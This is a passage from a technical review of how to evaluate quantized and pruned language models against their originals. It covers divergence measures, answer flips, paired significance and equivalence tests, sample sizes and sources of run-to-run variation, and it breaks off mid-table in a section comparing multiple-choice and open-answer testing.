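On text that follows the dense model's own probabilities, KL divergence equals the rise in log perplexity. Dutta and colleagues argue that perplexity still hides changes, because tokens that become more likely offset those that become less likely. To illustrate this, they added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B. Perplexity stayed at 5.70, but KL divergence rose to 5.67, and the rate at which the model's top choice matched the real next token fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

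This illustration is probably flawed. A KL divergence of 5.67 should multiply perplexity by roughly e^5.67, or nearly 300. Perplexity could stay the same only if the noisy values no longer added up to a probability of 1. The paper's plots for real quantized models still support the milder point that rises and falls on individual tokens partly cancel in the average.

### How distance turns into changed tokens

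Dutta and colleagues found that KL divergence and flips on MMLU rank the quantized models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. They didn't work out how many flips a given divergence implies. Felicio (2026) worked this out in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, using 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open models. The copies came from nine kinds of change, including GPTQ, AWQ, SparseGPT, Wanda, layer removal and random noise.

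In this study, a flip is a change in the most probable next token. Felicio gives both models the same fixed text and checks at each position whether they rank the same token highest out of the whole vocabulary, regardless of whether that token is correct. Dutta and colleagues instead count a benchmark flip only when a model's choice among the listed options changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

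The flip rate counted this way nearly equals the total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.06 therefore means that about 6% of the top tokens changed.

The most likely token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half the top margin. With probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, the margin is 0.10, so at least 0.05 has to move from the first token to the second to make them equal. This rule alone would allow several times more flips than real compression produces. The ratio near 1 is an observed regularity, which Felicio could largely reproduce by adding random noise to the dense models' outputs. The ratio also stayed near 1 for eight of the models on a new collection of computer code, but it fell to about 0.91 on code for one model from outside the original 19.

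KL divergence requires a more complicated conversion:

flip rate ≈ κ · √KL

The square root appears because doubling the disturbance doubles the shift in the margin but quadruples the KL divergence, as in the three-token example. The factor κ depends on the model and the text, and it ranged from 0.13 to 0.565. For a KL divergence of 0.04, the square root is 0.2, so the share of top tokens that changed can be as low as 2.6% or as high as 11.3%, depending on κ.

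The factor varies so much mainly because researchers average KL divergence over all tokens before taking the square root. Two texts with an average KL divergence of 0.01 both get a square root of 0.1, however the divergence is spread across their tokens. If every token has a divergence of 0.01, the average of the individual square roots is also 0.1. If one token in 25 has 0.25 and the rest have zero, that average is only 0.02. Solutions to GSM8K problems resemble the second case, since most of their tokens are almost certain and a few carry most of the divergence.

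Within one model and one text, this causes almost no ranking errors. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, and KL divergence put only 0.2% of them in the wrong order. When the pairs came from different models and texts, KL divergence put 10.8% in the wrong order, compared with 1.3% for total variation. The square root also makes improvements look bigger than they are, since halving the KL divergence removes only about 30% of the changed tokens.

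The simple ratio for total variation doesn't carry over to benchmark answers. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested models in two 4-bit formats of llama.cpp, a program for running quantized models on ordinary computers. Q4_0 uses 4 bits throughout, while Q4_K keeps some sensitive parts at higher precision. Their results for PIQA include:

| Model and format | Change in accuracy | Flip rate | Total variation |
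|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Q4_K | −1.2 | 3.26% | 0.009 |
| Mistral-7B, Q4_0 | −1.9 | 4.08% | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_K | −0.2 | 2.72% | 0.052 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_0 | −0.1 | 4.08% | 0.215 |
| Teuken-7B, Q4_K | +0.3 | 3.43% | 0.136 |
| Teuken-7B, Q4_0 | −0.2 | 4.84% | 0.560 |

The two formats gave Llama-3.1-8B almost the same accuracy, but its total variation was four times as high with Q4_0 as with the other format. Qamar and colleagues take this as evidence of a real difference between the formats that accuracy doesn't capture. Within each model, the format with the higher total variation also had more flips, but this relation did not hold between models. Teuken-7B's total variation with Q4_0 was nearly 19 times Mistral-7B's, yet their flip rates were similar, and Mistral-7B lost more accuracy.

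One reason is that Qamar and colleagues measure total variation only for the first token after the prompt, but PIQA's options are whole sentences whose scores depend on every token. Much of the probability that shifts at the first position may also go to words that no option begins with.

A low flip rate can also mislead. In their BoolQ results, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2B had no flips, even at 2 bits, and scored 62.2% at every precision because both models answered "True" to every question. A flip rate of zero is reassuring only if the dense model's answers depended on the questions.

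### Closeness or quality

Dutta and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a compressed model by how closely it matches the original, as well as by its accuracy. People compress a model because they want the same model at a lower cost, and a gain on one question doesn't help a user whose own prompt has stopped working. Flips may also be a sign of damage that the benchmark can't detect. Among the larger models they tested, those with more flips on MMLU tended to get lower ratings for their written answers. They add that a flip is only a warning sign, and that accuracy may be enough if the intended use closely resembles the benchmark.

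One objection to distance measures is that they count a corrected mistake as damage. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters in practice, using 69 quantized versions from various publishers, 28 of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. They compared each version's KL divergence from its 16-bit original, measured on Wikipedia text, with its average score on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and the use of software tools.

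Across all the releases, a higher KL divergence went with a lower score. Among the releases close to the original, this relation disappeared:

| Rank correlation of KL divergence with score | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All releases | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Near the original | 0.00 (17 releases) | −0.24 (16 releases) |
| Further away | −0.80 | −0.94 |

The strong overall correlation thus came mostly from badly damaged versions, many of them at 2 or 3 bits. Someone choosing a version would rarely consider those. Thirteen other measures, including perplexity and the share of unchanged top tokens, failed in the same way for versions close to the original model.

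Nikolić and colleagues explain the result by splitting a score into two parts. If the compressed model has V flips on N questions, and a fraction f of them are gains, then

score = dense score + V · (2f − 1) / N

V is the number of answers that flip between correct and incorrect, and f is the fraction of those flips that are gains. In the example with 1,000 MMLU questions, V is 56 and f is 24/56, or 0.43. The formula gives 56 × (−0.143) / 1,000, which is a loss of 0.8 points. If half of the flips had been gains, the score would have stayed the same regardless of the number of flips.

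KL divergence tracked the volume of flips well. Among copies close to the original, its correlation with the number of flips was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with the direction of the flips were −0.14 and −0.41, neither statistically significant. Felicio likewise found that KL divergence correctly ranked copies of the same model by how many tokens changed. Felicio also gives an extreme example of the difference between volume and direction. Magnitude pruning and Wanda moved Gemma-3-4B equally far from the original on GSM8K and changed nearly the same share of top tokens, but accuracy fell 33.3 points with magnitude pruning and rose 4.8 points with Wanda.

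Measuring KL divergence on the test prompts themselves didn't help much in predicting which quantized version would solve a problem. Nikolić and colleagues compared one quantized version of Qwen with each of five others, using only coding problems that exactly one of the pair solved. The version with the lower KL divergence on a problem was the one that solved it 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

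The correlations among releases near the original are uncertain because there are so few of them. The 95% intervals run from −0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to 0.33 for Devstral, so a moderate relation remains possible. Nikolić and colleagues also set the boundary of the near-original group where the correlation was not significant, which makes the result partly circular. When they instead included all releases that kept at least 99% of the dense score, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.23. This avoids the circularity, but selecting models with nearly equal scores also weakens any correlation with the score.

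These releases may also hardly differ in quality. Of the 16 Devstral versions near the original, 15 scored between 69.0 and 70.0. Two publishers had both released six of the formats, and the two versions of each format had almost identical KL divergences. Yet their scores differed by up to 1.4 points, more than the range that covers those 15 versions. If most of the remaining spread is chance, no measure could rank the versions, and KL divergence's failure to do so is little evidence against it in particular. Either way, a slightly lower KL divergence is no reason to expect better answers.

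The researchers also have an interest in the outcome, because they work for ByteShape, a company that published some of the releases. ByteShape's versions often had a relatively high KL divergence for their size, and one had the highest score of all the Qwen releases. A finding that KL divergence matters little for releases close to the original model therefore suits the company, though this doesn't make the measurements wrong.

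### Which uses call for which measure

Closeness to the dense model is the right standard when another system depends on that model's exact output. The clearest case is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. If the large model always picks its most likely token, it rejects any drafted token that differs from its own choice, even a better one. Felicio tested this with compressed and smaller Qwen3 models as drafters. Total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. Agreement is also necessary when a compressed model has to reproduce stored answers, or when software tests compare a new version's output with the old one's. For such uses, Felicio recommends counting the changed tokens on the actual prompts, which takes no more work than computing a divergence.

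Accuracy matters more to someone who wants a model for a particular task and doesn't care whether it behaves like the original. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using KL divergence to discard damaged versions and then testing the rest on the task itself. Accuracy is also the better guide for a pruned model that has been trained further. That training is meant to change the model's answers, so a high flip rate may be a sign that it worked.

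Papers on compression methods usually claim that the compressed model can replace the original, so both accuracy and the number of changed answers are relevant. Reporting how many questions the compressed model newly gets right, and how many it newly gets wrong, gives much of this information and requires no extra runs, because the evaluation harness already stores the result for every question. Readers can then calculate the change in accuracy and the flip rate, and estimate how much of a small accuracy gap could be due to chance.

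## How large an accuracy gap must be to count as evidence

A compressed model that scores half a point below the original may be slightly worse, or the benchmark's questions may happen to suit it less well. Telling these apart requires knowing how much scores vary by chance. This is easy to calculate for a single score, but for the difference between a dense model and its compressed copy it depends on how many questions only the compressed model answers correctly and how many only the dense model does. Most compression papers do not publish these counts.

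### From one score to a difference

Treat the n questions of a benchmark as a random sample from a large pool of similar questions, and let p be the share of the pool that the model would answer correctly. Each question scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of that score, its average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

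SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

An accuracy of 70% on WinoGrande's 1,267 questions has a standard error of √(0.21 / 1,267), or 1.3 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors, or 2.5 points, of the true value.

The harness prints a standard error beside each score, but papers sometimes report the wider 95% margin instead. Biderman and colleagues give GPT-NeoX-20B's ARC-Challenge score as 38.0 ± 2.78%. The standard error formula gives 1.42 percentage points, so their margin is 1.96 standard errors. A reader who mistook it for one standard error would think the score about half as precise as it is.

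Suppose two models both score about 70% on the same 1,267 WinoGrande questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and this shared effect cancels in the difference. If each model had instead answered its own random set of 1,267 questions, the variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √2 times 1.3, or 1.8 points.

The correct error comes from scoring each question by what changed: +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 if both models were right or both wrong. Let G and L be the shares of gains and losses. The average of these values is G − L, the change in accuracy. The average of their squares is G + L, the flip rate. Therefore

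SE of the difference = √( (G + L − (G − L)²) / n ) ≈ √( flip rate / n )

The approximation, which does not depend on the accuracy p, holds when gains and losses nearly balance. If 8% of the WinoGrande questions flip, half in each direction, the standard error is √(0.08 / 1,267), or 0.8 points, which is less than half the unpaired figure.

The table applies both formulas to all seven benchmarks, with the two parts of ARC listed separately. The accuracies and flip rates are the averages that Dutta and colleagues found for five chat models under 4-bit bitsandbytes quantization. They did not report BoolQ, so that row uses Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy and has no flip rate.

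| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy | SE of one score | SE of a difference, unpaired | Flip rate | SE of a difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 72.3% | 0.92 | 1.30 | 5.8% | 0.49 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 50.1% | 1.46 | 2.07 | 7.7% | 0.81 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 82.0% | 0.67 | 0.95 | – | – |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 78.7% | 0.96 | 1.35 | 5.1% | 0.53 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 72.0% | 1.26 | 1.78 | 8.5% | 0.82 |
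| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 68.5% | 0.65 | 0.92 | 8.0% | 0.39 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 60.4% | 0.41 | 0.58 | 8.5% | 0.25 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 78.8% | 0.41 | 0.58 | 4.0% | 0.20 |

A one-point loss in accuracy is about five standard errors on HellaSwag but little more than one on WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge. Heavier compression flips more answers between correct and incorrect, which increases the paired standard error.

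### McNemar's test

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar turned this reasoning into a test. Questions on which the two models agree say nothing about which is better, so the test looks only at the flips. If the models are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance in about 5% of comparisons between equally good models. Take 101 flips on WinoGrande, which is 8% of the questions. With 61 losses and 40 gains, the statistic is 21² / 101 = 4.4, so the difference is significant. It amounts to 1.7 points. With 55 losses and 46 gains the statistic is 0.8, and a fair coin produces such splits all the time.

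Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues adapted the test to compressed models in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026). They calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead of an approximation, and they test only for losses, since an improvement is no reason to reject a compressed model. Their script runs on the harness's output. They also warn, citing Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), that treating the harness's two standard errors as independent overstates the standard error of the difference.

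They tried the test on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where p is the probability of so many losses among the flips if nothing had got worse:

| Version | Losses | Gains | Change in accuracy | Paired SE | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
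| 8-bit attention and cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.19 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | 0.22 | under 10⁻¹⁴ |

The loss of 0.79 points is more than four paired standard errors. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 0.44 points, which would make the loss look borderline. The two 8-bit versions have nearly the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only one lost accuracy.

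A significant result still does not identify the cause. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. Kübler and colleagues reran part of the evaluation in other software, found a much smaller loss, and concluded that the program serving the model had a bug.

A tester who only wants to detect damage can leave out questions that rarely flip, because questions on which the two models agree don't help detect it. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed nearly half of the benchmark but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache. Accuracy on the remaining questions means little by itself, but the comparison is almost as sensitive and takes about half the time.

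### The average over several benchmarks

Method papers usually base their claims on an unweighted average. If the k tasks have standard errors SE₁ to SE_k, the standard error of their average is

√( SE₁² + … + SE_k² ) / k

Xu and colleagues published errors of 1.3, 0.4, 1.0, 1.0, 1.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 2.2 points for their eight tasks. The squares of these errors sum to 11.9, so the eight-task average has an error of √11.9 / 8, or about 0.43 points. An unpaired difference between two such averages has an error of about 0.6 points.

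OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions, has the largest error. It contributes 41% of the variance of the average, while HellaSwag, with twenty times as many questions, contributes 1%. Adding a small benchmark to an unweighted average can therefore make the average noisier.

A one-point lead is 1.6 unpaired standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. In the comparison of pruning with training from scratch, unstructured Wanda led by 0.9 points (1.5 standard errors) and unstructured SparseGPT by 1.2 (2.0). Pairing would reduce the error by an amount that depends on flip counts, which the tables omit. If 8% of the answers flipped on every task, the error would be 0.27 points and a one-point lead would be convincing. But two models trained separately disagree more often than a model and its quantized copy. At a flip rate of 20%, the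 error would be 0.43 points and a one-point lead would be 2.3 standard errors. The Wanda lead would then be near the usual threshold of two standard errors, even counting only the error from question sampling.

### No significant difference and equivalence

Compression researchers mostly want to show that two models are equally good, but a test for differences cannot show that. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) states that "'Not significantly different from zero' is not 'equivalent.'" A nonsignificant result can mean that the models are alike or that the benchmark is too small to detect a difference. With 50 questions, almost no compressed model would differ significantly from the original.

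An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that two models differ meaningfully in accuracy unless the data rule this out. The tester first fixes a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, must then rule out a loss of m or more and a gain of m or more. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval, the observed difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies entirely between −m and +m.

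Suppose a compressed model loses 0.5 points on WinoGrande and 8% of the answers flip. The 90% interval for the change runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.8. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero. The models are equivalent by a 2-point standard because the whole interval lies within that margin, but they are not equivalent by a 1-point standard, since a loss of 1.5 points remains quite possible.

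A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, quantizing the attention and cache of Llama-3.3-70B to 8 bits lowered accuracy by 0.29 points (p = 0.025), with a 90% interval of 0.05 to 0.52 points. The model did get worse, but an evaluator who accepts losses of up to 1 point can ignore the difference because the whole interval is below that margin.

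Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the interval, because otherwise they could certify any result by picking a margin just outside it. No formula gives the right margin, which depends on how the result will be used. A one-point gap may be trivial for a chatbot but decisive in a paper that claims a half-point lead over a rival.

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, call a quantized model "task-lossless" if it preserves accuracy to within the dense model's own variation between runs. Most open models answer with some randomness, so the same model's score changes by about 1% from run to run. In practice, they require the quantized model to keep at least 99% of the dense model's average score, with three runs per model. By this standard, they compressed Qwen3.5-27B to 3.3 bits per weight.

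The 99% rule works like a margin, but it uses the measured score and ignores the uncertainty around it. A model whose true recovery is 98.5% can pass by luck. The results for Qwen3-8B show how much scores can vary by chance. The 5.70-bit version, built to a stricter standard, recovered 99.3%, while the more compressed 4.72-bit version recovered 100.3%. On MMLU with written reasoning, the 5.70-bit version scored 2.3 points below the original and the 4.72-bit version scored 0.6 points above it. The extra compression is unlikely to have improved the model.

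The stricter standard, "distribution-lossless", requires the next-token probabilities to overlap by about 99% on average, which is a total variation of 0.01. Most models needed 5 to 6 bits to meet it. On GSM8K, the task-lossless Qwen3-8B generated 2.2% more reasoning tokens than the original, a highly significant increase, while the distribution-lossless version generated no more than the original. A quantized model can therefore match the original's accuracy but cost more to run.

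### How many questions an equivalence test needs

A sample has to be large enough for truly equal models to have a good chance of passing. The usual target is 80%. The observed difference passes if it is smaller than m − 1.645 · SE in either direction. For equal models to pass 80% of the time, each side may fail 10% of the time, so m − 1.645 · SE must equal 1.282 · SE. Substituting √(flip rate / n) for the standard error gives

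n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · flip rate / m² ≈ 8.6 · flip rate / m²

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) tabulates such requirements, based on flip rates in public test results. Its main example compares two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one made with GPTQ and one with AWQ, on 1,000 GSM8K problems. They scored 74.3% and 73.7%, a gap of 0.58 points, but 17.7% of the answers flipped, 9.1% in one direction and 8.5% in the other. Singh calculated that certifying the two as equivalent within 2 points would take 2,730 problems, nearly three times as many as he ran and twice as many as GSM8K's test set contains.

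Even that figure is too low, because Singh's formula uses 0.842 where the one above uses 1.282. That allows a 20% chance of failure on each side, so equal models would pass only 60% of the time instead of the stated 80%. The correct number for the example is about 3,780. The next table gives his figures and the corrected ones for four benchmarks, each at its median flip rate.

| Benchmark | Flip rate | Singh's figure, 2-point margin | Corrected, 2 points | Corrected, 1 point | Questions available |
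|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.5% | 695 | 960 | 3,850 | 10,042 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 6,560 | 1,319 |
| WinoGrande | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 | 7,850 | 1,267 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 14,042 |

HellaSwag and MMLU have enough questions to support even a 1-point margin. WinoGrande is too small to support a 2-point margin, and the smallest it can support at this flip rate is about 2.5 points. Singh stresses that a benchmark's difficulty does not determine how many questions it needs. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only a third as many questions, because fewer of its answers flip.

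All these numbers assume that the two models have the same true accuracy. If the compressed model is actually 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, the true gap is only 1 point below the margin. At a flip rate of 8%, the test would then need about 4,950 questions, almost four times as many as WinoGrande has.

### An audit of published claims

Singh also checked whether published claims of equivalence meet such a standard. He collected 17 from method papers, description pages of quantized models and software vendors' documentation. One did not make the claim in words, which left 16. None of the sources had stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number measured afterwards. None had released question-by-question results for the tasks in its claim, though three had done so for other tasks.

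Five of the claims lacked the information needed for a calculation or used a measure without right and wrong answers. For the other 11, Singh assumed a 2-point margin and estimated the flip rate from similar models. Ten of these claims were tested on enough questions. The GPTQ paper used 1,838 questions but needed 2,010, though a slightly lower assumed flip rate would have made 1,838 enough. Since the required numbers of questions come from the same formula, they should all be about 39% higher, so more than one claim may have been tested on too few.

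The audit therefore gives little support to the idea that compression papers use far too few questions, at least for a margin as wide as 2 points. Its stronger finding is that outsiders cannot check the claims, because the margins and the individual answers are missing. Singh does not call any of the claims false. He also discloses that for ten days he reported four claims as falling short, because he had treated each source's largest measured gap as a margin the source had promised to meet. He later withdrew that reading.

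Singh gathered 1,707 paired comparisons from public records to find realistic flip rates. The first Open LLM Leaderboard supplied 1,398 of them, which cover volunteers' quantized copies of models from 2023. The other 309 are Red Hat's tests of quantized Llama-3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters.

| | Leaderboard | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median change in accuracy | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
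| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significant difference | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

In both groups, the number of flipped answers was about five times the net gap. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers still flipped in 128 of them. Most comparisons could show neither a difference nor equivalence.

The factor of five is limited evidence about compression because most of the comparisons probably cover a single MMLU subject, which has 246 questions on average. If 13.7% of those answers flip and the model is no worse, chance alone produces a typical gap of 1.6 points, so much of the median gap of 2.6 points may be noise. On larger question sets the noise would shrink while the flip rate stayed the same, so the factor would change. The small question sets also explain the high share of undecided comparisons, and pooling the subjects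 of one model would decide many of them.

Singh asks that a report include a margin declared in advance, a paired test at that margin, the flip rate beside the net change, the sample size compared with the one required, and the result for every question. He released flipeval, software for these calculations, along with the 1,707 comparisons, the audit table and all the individual answers from his experiments.

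### Variation that more questions cannot remove

The formulas so far treat the compressed model as fixed and only the questions as random. But repeating the compression produces a slightly different model each time, and a claim about the compression method should hold for these models too.

The calibration data is the best-studied source of this variation. Singh cites Williams and Aletras (2024), who found that accuracy varied substantially between calibration sets, but also Paglieri and colleagues (2024), who found newer models largely insensitive to them. Both studies varied the kind of text. Singh drew every sample from one source, C4, and changed only which 128 passages each one contained. He quantized four models to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, using the same five samples for both methods. The ranges below are the differences between the best and worst of the five results, in points.

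| Model | Test | Gap between the methods' averages | Range, GPTQ | Range, AWQ | Winner changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.8 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 9.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 3.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.5 | yes |
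| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | yes |

In five of the eight cases, the better method depended on the calibration sample. On GSM8K, some of this variation comes from testing on only 1,000 problems. The limited number of questions can't explain the variation on MMLU, where a range of 4.0 points over five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7, roughly four times the standard error of an MMLU score. Testing on more questions would not reduce this standard deviation, but averaging over k calibration samples divides it by √k, so five samples bring it down to about 0.8. Singh found the ranking of the five-sample averages fairly stable in six of the eight cases.

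The experiment covers only 4-bit quantization with two methods. Results may vary less with the calibration sample under milder compression. When Helcig and colleagues quantized models to the stricter of their two standards, a new calibration sample changed the overlap of the next-token probabilities by at most 0.0005. The calibration sample is the only random choice in the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT, so it is in effect their pruning seed.

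Further training adds more randomness, through the order of the data and, for a model trained from scratch, the starting weights. Xu and colleagues trained two pairs of nearly equivalent models from scratch, and the models in each pair differed by 0.9 points. Taken at face value, these gaps imply that the standard error of a difference between two training runs, including question noise, is about 0.9 points instead of 0.6. Two pairs give only a very rough estimate, but on that basis the one-point lead is about one standard error and no longer counts as evidence. Repeating the training with several seeds would settle the question, but it would take another 250 billion tokens for each from-scratch model.

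In few-shot tests, giving both models the same solved examples removes most of the examples' effect on the accuracy gap. One set may still happen to suit the compressed model better, and measuring how much requires repeating the test with other sets.

### Batches and numerical kernels

The same weights don't always produce the same answers. Processors round after every operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the type of processor, the batch size and the kernel (the low-level routine that carries out the multiplication). When two options are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher.

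Kübler and colleagues ran the unquantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under four conditions that should not affect its answers: a plain repeat, different software, one processor instead of eight, and an older processor type. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers flipped. In the plain repeat, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, where the model writes out a solution and one changed token can change everything after it. No multiple-choice answers flipped in that repeat. On the older processors, 1.5% of MMLU-Pro answers and 7.4% of MATH answers flipped.

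Total accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points in all four cases, but accuracy on one small benchmark changed by 0.5 points. Kübler and colleagues cite a study of reasoning models by Yuan and colleagues (2025), in which such changes shifted accuracy by up to 9%. A tiny difference has more room to grow over a long chain of reasoning. Abbas and colleagues found that rearranging the batches alone can change several percent of the answers in models with 8-bit activations.

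Rounding also affects the compression step. *SHq* (2026) reports that GPTQ reproduced every weight exactly when run again on the same type of processor, but produced a slightly different model on another type. For Qwen3-8B at 3 bits, the KL divergence from the original mostly differed by 1% to 2% between processor types. That difference is far smaller than the effect of a new calibration sample.

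The standard error printed by the harness describes one model's score on one task and includes only the variation from which questions were sampled. It leaves out the pairing with the dense model, which would make the error of a difference smaller. It also leaves out variation from the calibration sample, training seed, solved examples, batches and hardware, which would make that error larger. For two models run side by side on a large benchmark, adding up the printed errors overstates the noise from the questions and can still understate the total noise.

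### Many comparisons at once

At a 5% threshold, one in 20 comparisons between equally good models will look significant, and compression papers often contain hundreds of comparisons. Comparing each of Xu and colleagues' eight pruned models with a model trained from scratch for longer, on eight benchmarks, gives 64 comparisons. About three of them would look significant by chance if the models were equally good.

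They print differences in grey when they are smaller than one score's standard error, which is a much looser filter than a 5% threshold. The unpaired standard error of a difference is √2 times as large as that of one score, so two equally good models would differ by enough to avoid the grey 48% of the time. Three of the eight differences between unstructured Wanda and the from-scratch model it was compared with were that large, which is no more than chance would produce if the two models were equally good.

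The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each needs p below 0.005, so a difference has to reach 2.8 standard errors instead of 2.0. This stricter threshold makes small but real losses harder to find. A researcher can keep the number of tests down by naming the main comparison in advance.

Choosing the best of many results causes the same problem even without a formal test. If the averages of eight equally good methods each have an independent error of 0.43 points, the highest-scoring method will typically score 0.6 points above its true value and 1.2 points above the lowest. Testing all the methods on the same questions reduces these figures, and differences between calibration samples increase them. The same bias arises when a method's developers try several settings and report the one with the highest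 score. Rerunning the winner with new calibration data, on benchmarks that played no part in the choice, gives an estimate without this bias.

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from several benchmarks into a single decision. The first pools all the flips as if from one large test, which works best if compression does a little damage on every benchmark. The second takes the benchmark with the most significant loss and calculates how often chance would produce a loss at least as extreme on any of the six. It works best if only one ability suffers. The third, Fisher's method, combines the separate p-values through −2 · Σ ln pᵢ and is a compromise between the other two. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three gives p below 0.05, which could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, though it stayed well below that in their simulations.

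In the evaluation by Kübler and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 8-bit weights had 577 losses and 549 gains, and the pooled test found no significant difference (p = 0.21). The other two tests gave p-values of about 0.013, so the rule flags the model. The signal comes mainly from GPQA, with 17 losses and 4 gains, but the original model's accuracy there is 28.6%, barely above guessing. Kübler and colleagues tested 13 compressed versions, and a p-value of 0.013 is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.004 for that many comparisons.

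## Tests that compare choosing an answer with writing one

Even a precise multiple-choice score measures only how well a model picks from supplied answers, but most users want the model to write the answer itself. Pruned models lose more on open factual questions and on GSM8K than on most multiple-choice tests. Those tests also differ in content, so having to write the answer may not be the cause of the extra loss. Some researchers have therefore given a model the same questions in both multiple-choice and open form.

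### The same questions in three formats

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested Qwen3-8B before and after Wanda removed half of its weights. They took 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, which pairs every question with a passage that contains the answer. The model saw the passage in all three formats:

- In open generation, the model writes a short answer, always choosing the most probable next token. The answer counts as right if it contains the reference answer.
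- With candidates shown, the prompt also lists the right answer and three wrong ones, but the model still has to write.
- In multiple-choice scoring, the software compares the log-likelihoods of four answers, and the model writes nothing.

Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost 3.2 of its 65 points above chance, a normalized drop of 0.05. The normalized drop was 0.10 with candidates shown and 0.21 in open generation.

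Wen and colleagues then looked only at questions the dense model had answered correctly both when writing an answer and when choosing one. On 12% of these questions in English and 39% in Swahili, the pruned model still chose the right answer but no longer wrote it. They call such answers "demoted, not erased".

In an invented example, the dense model gives the first word of the right answer a probability of 0.40 and a rival word 0.30. Pruning changes these to 0.25 and 0.35, so the model now writes the rival word. It can still choose the right answer on the multiple-choice test because the rival is not among the options.

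The rank of the right answer's first token supports this account. On questions where the compressed model could still choose the right answer but could no longer write it, that token had a median rank of 3.5 among the model's 151,936 possible tokens. On questions that the dense model had already failed, the median rank was 17.

The second result comes from sampling ten answers to each of 100 questions per language. Pruning lowered the accuracy of the model's most probable answer from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one right answer among the ten fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. The pruned model is still less useful than the original, since a user can't tell which of the ten answers is right.

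The third is the effect of one solved example in the prompt, which greatly reduced the accuracy gap between the dense and pruned models in most of the languages tested:

| Language | Right answer chosen but no longer written | Gap without an example | Gap with one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 35% | 12.5 points | 1.0 |
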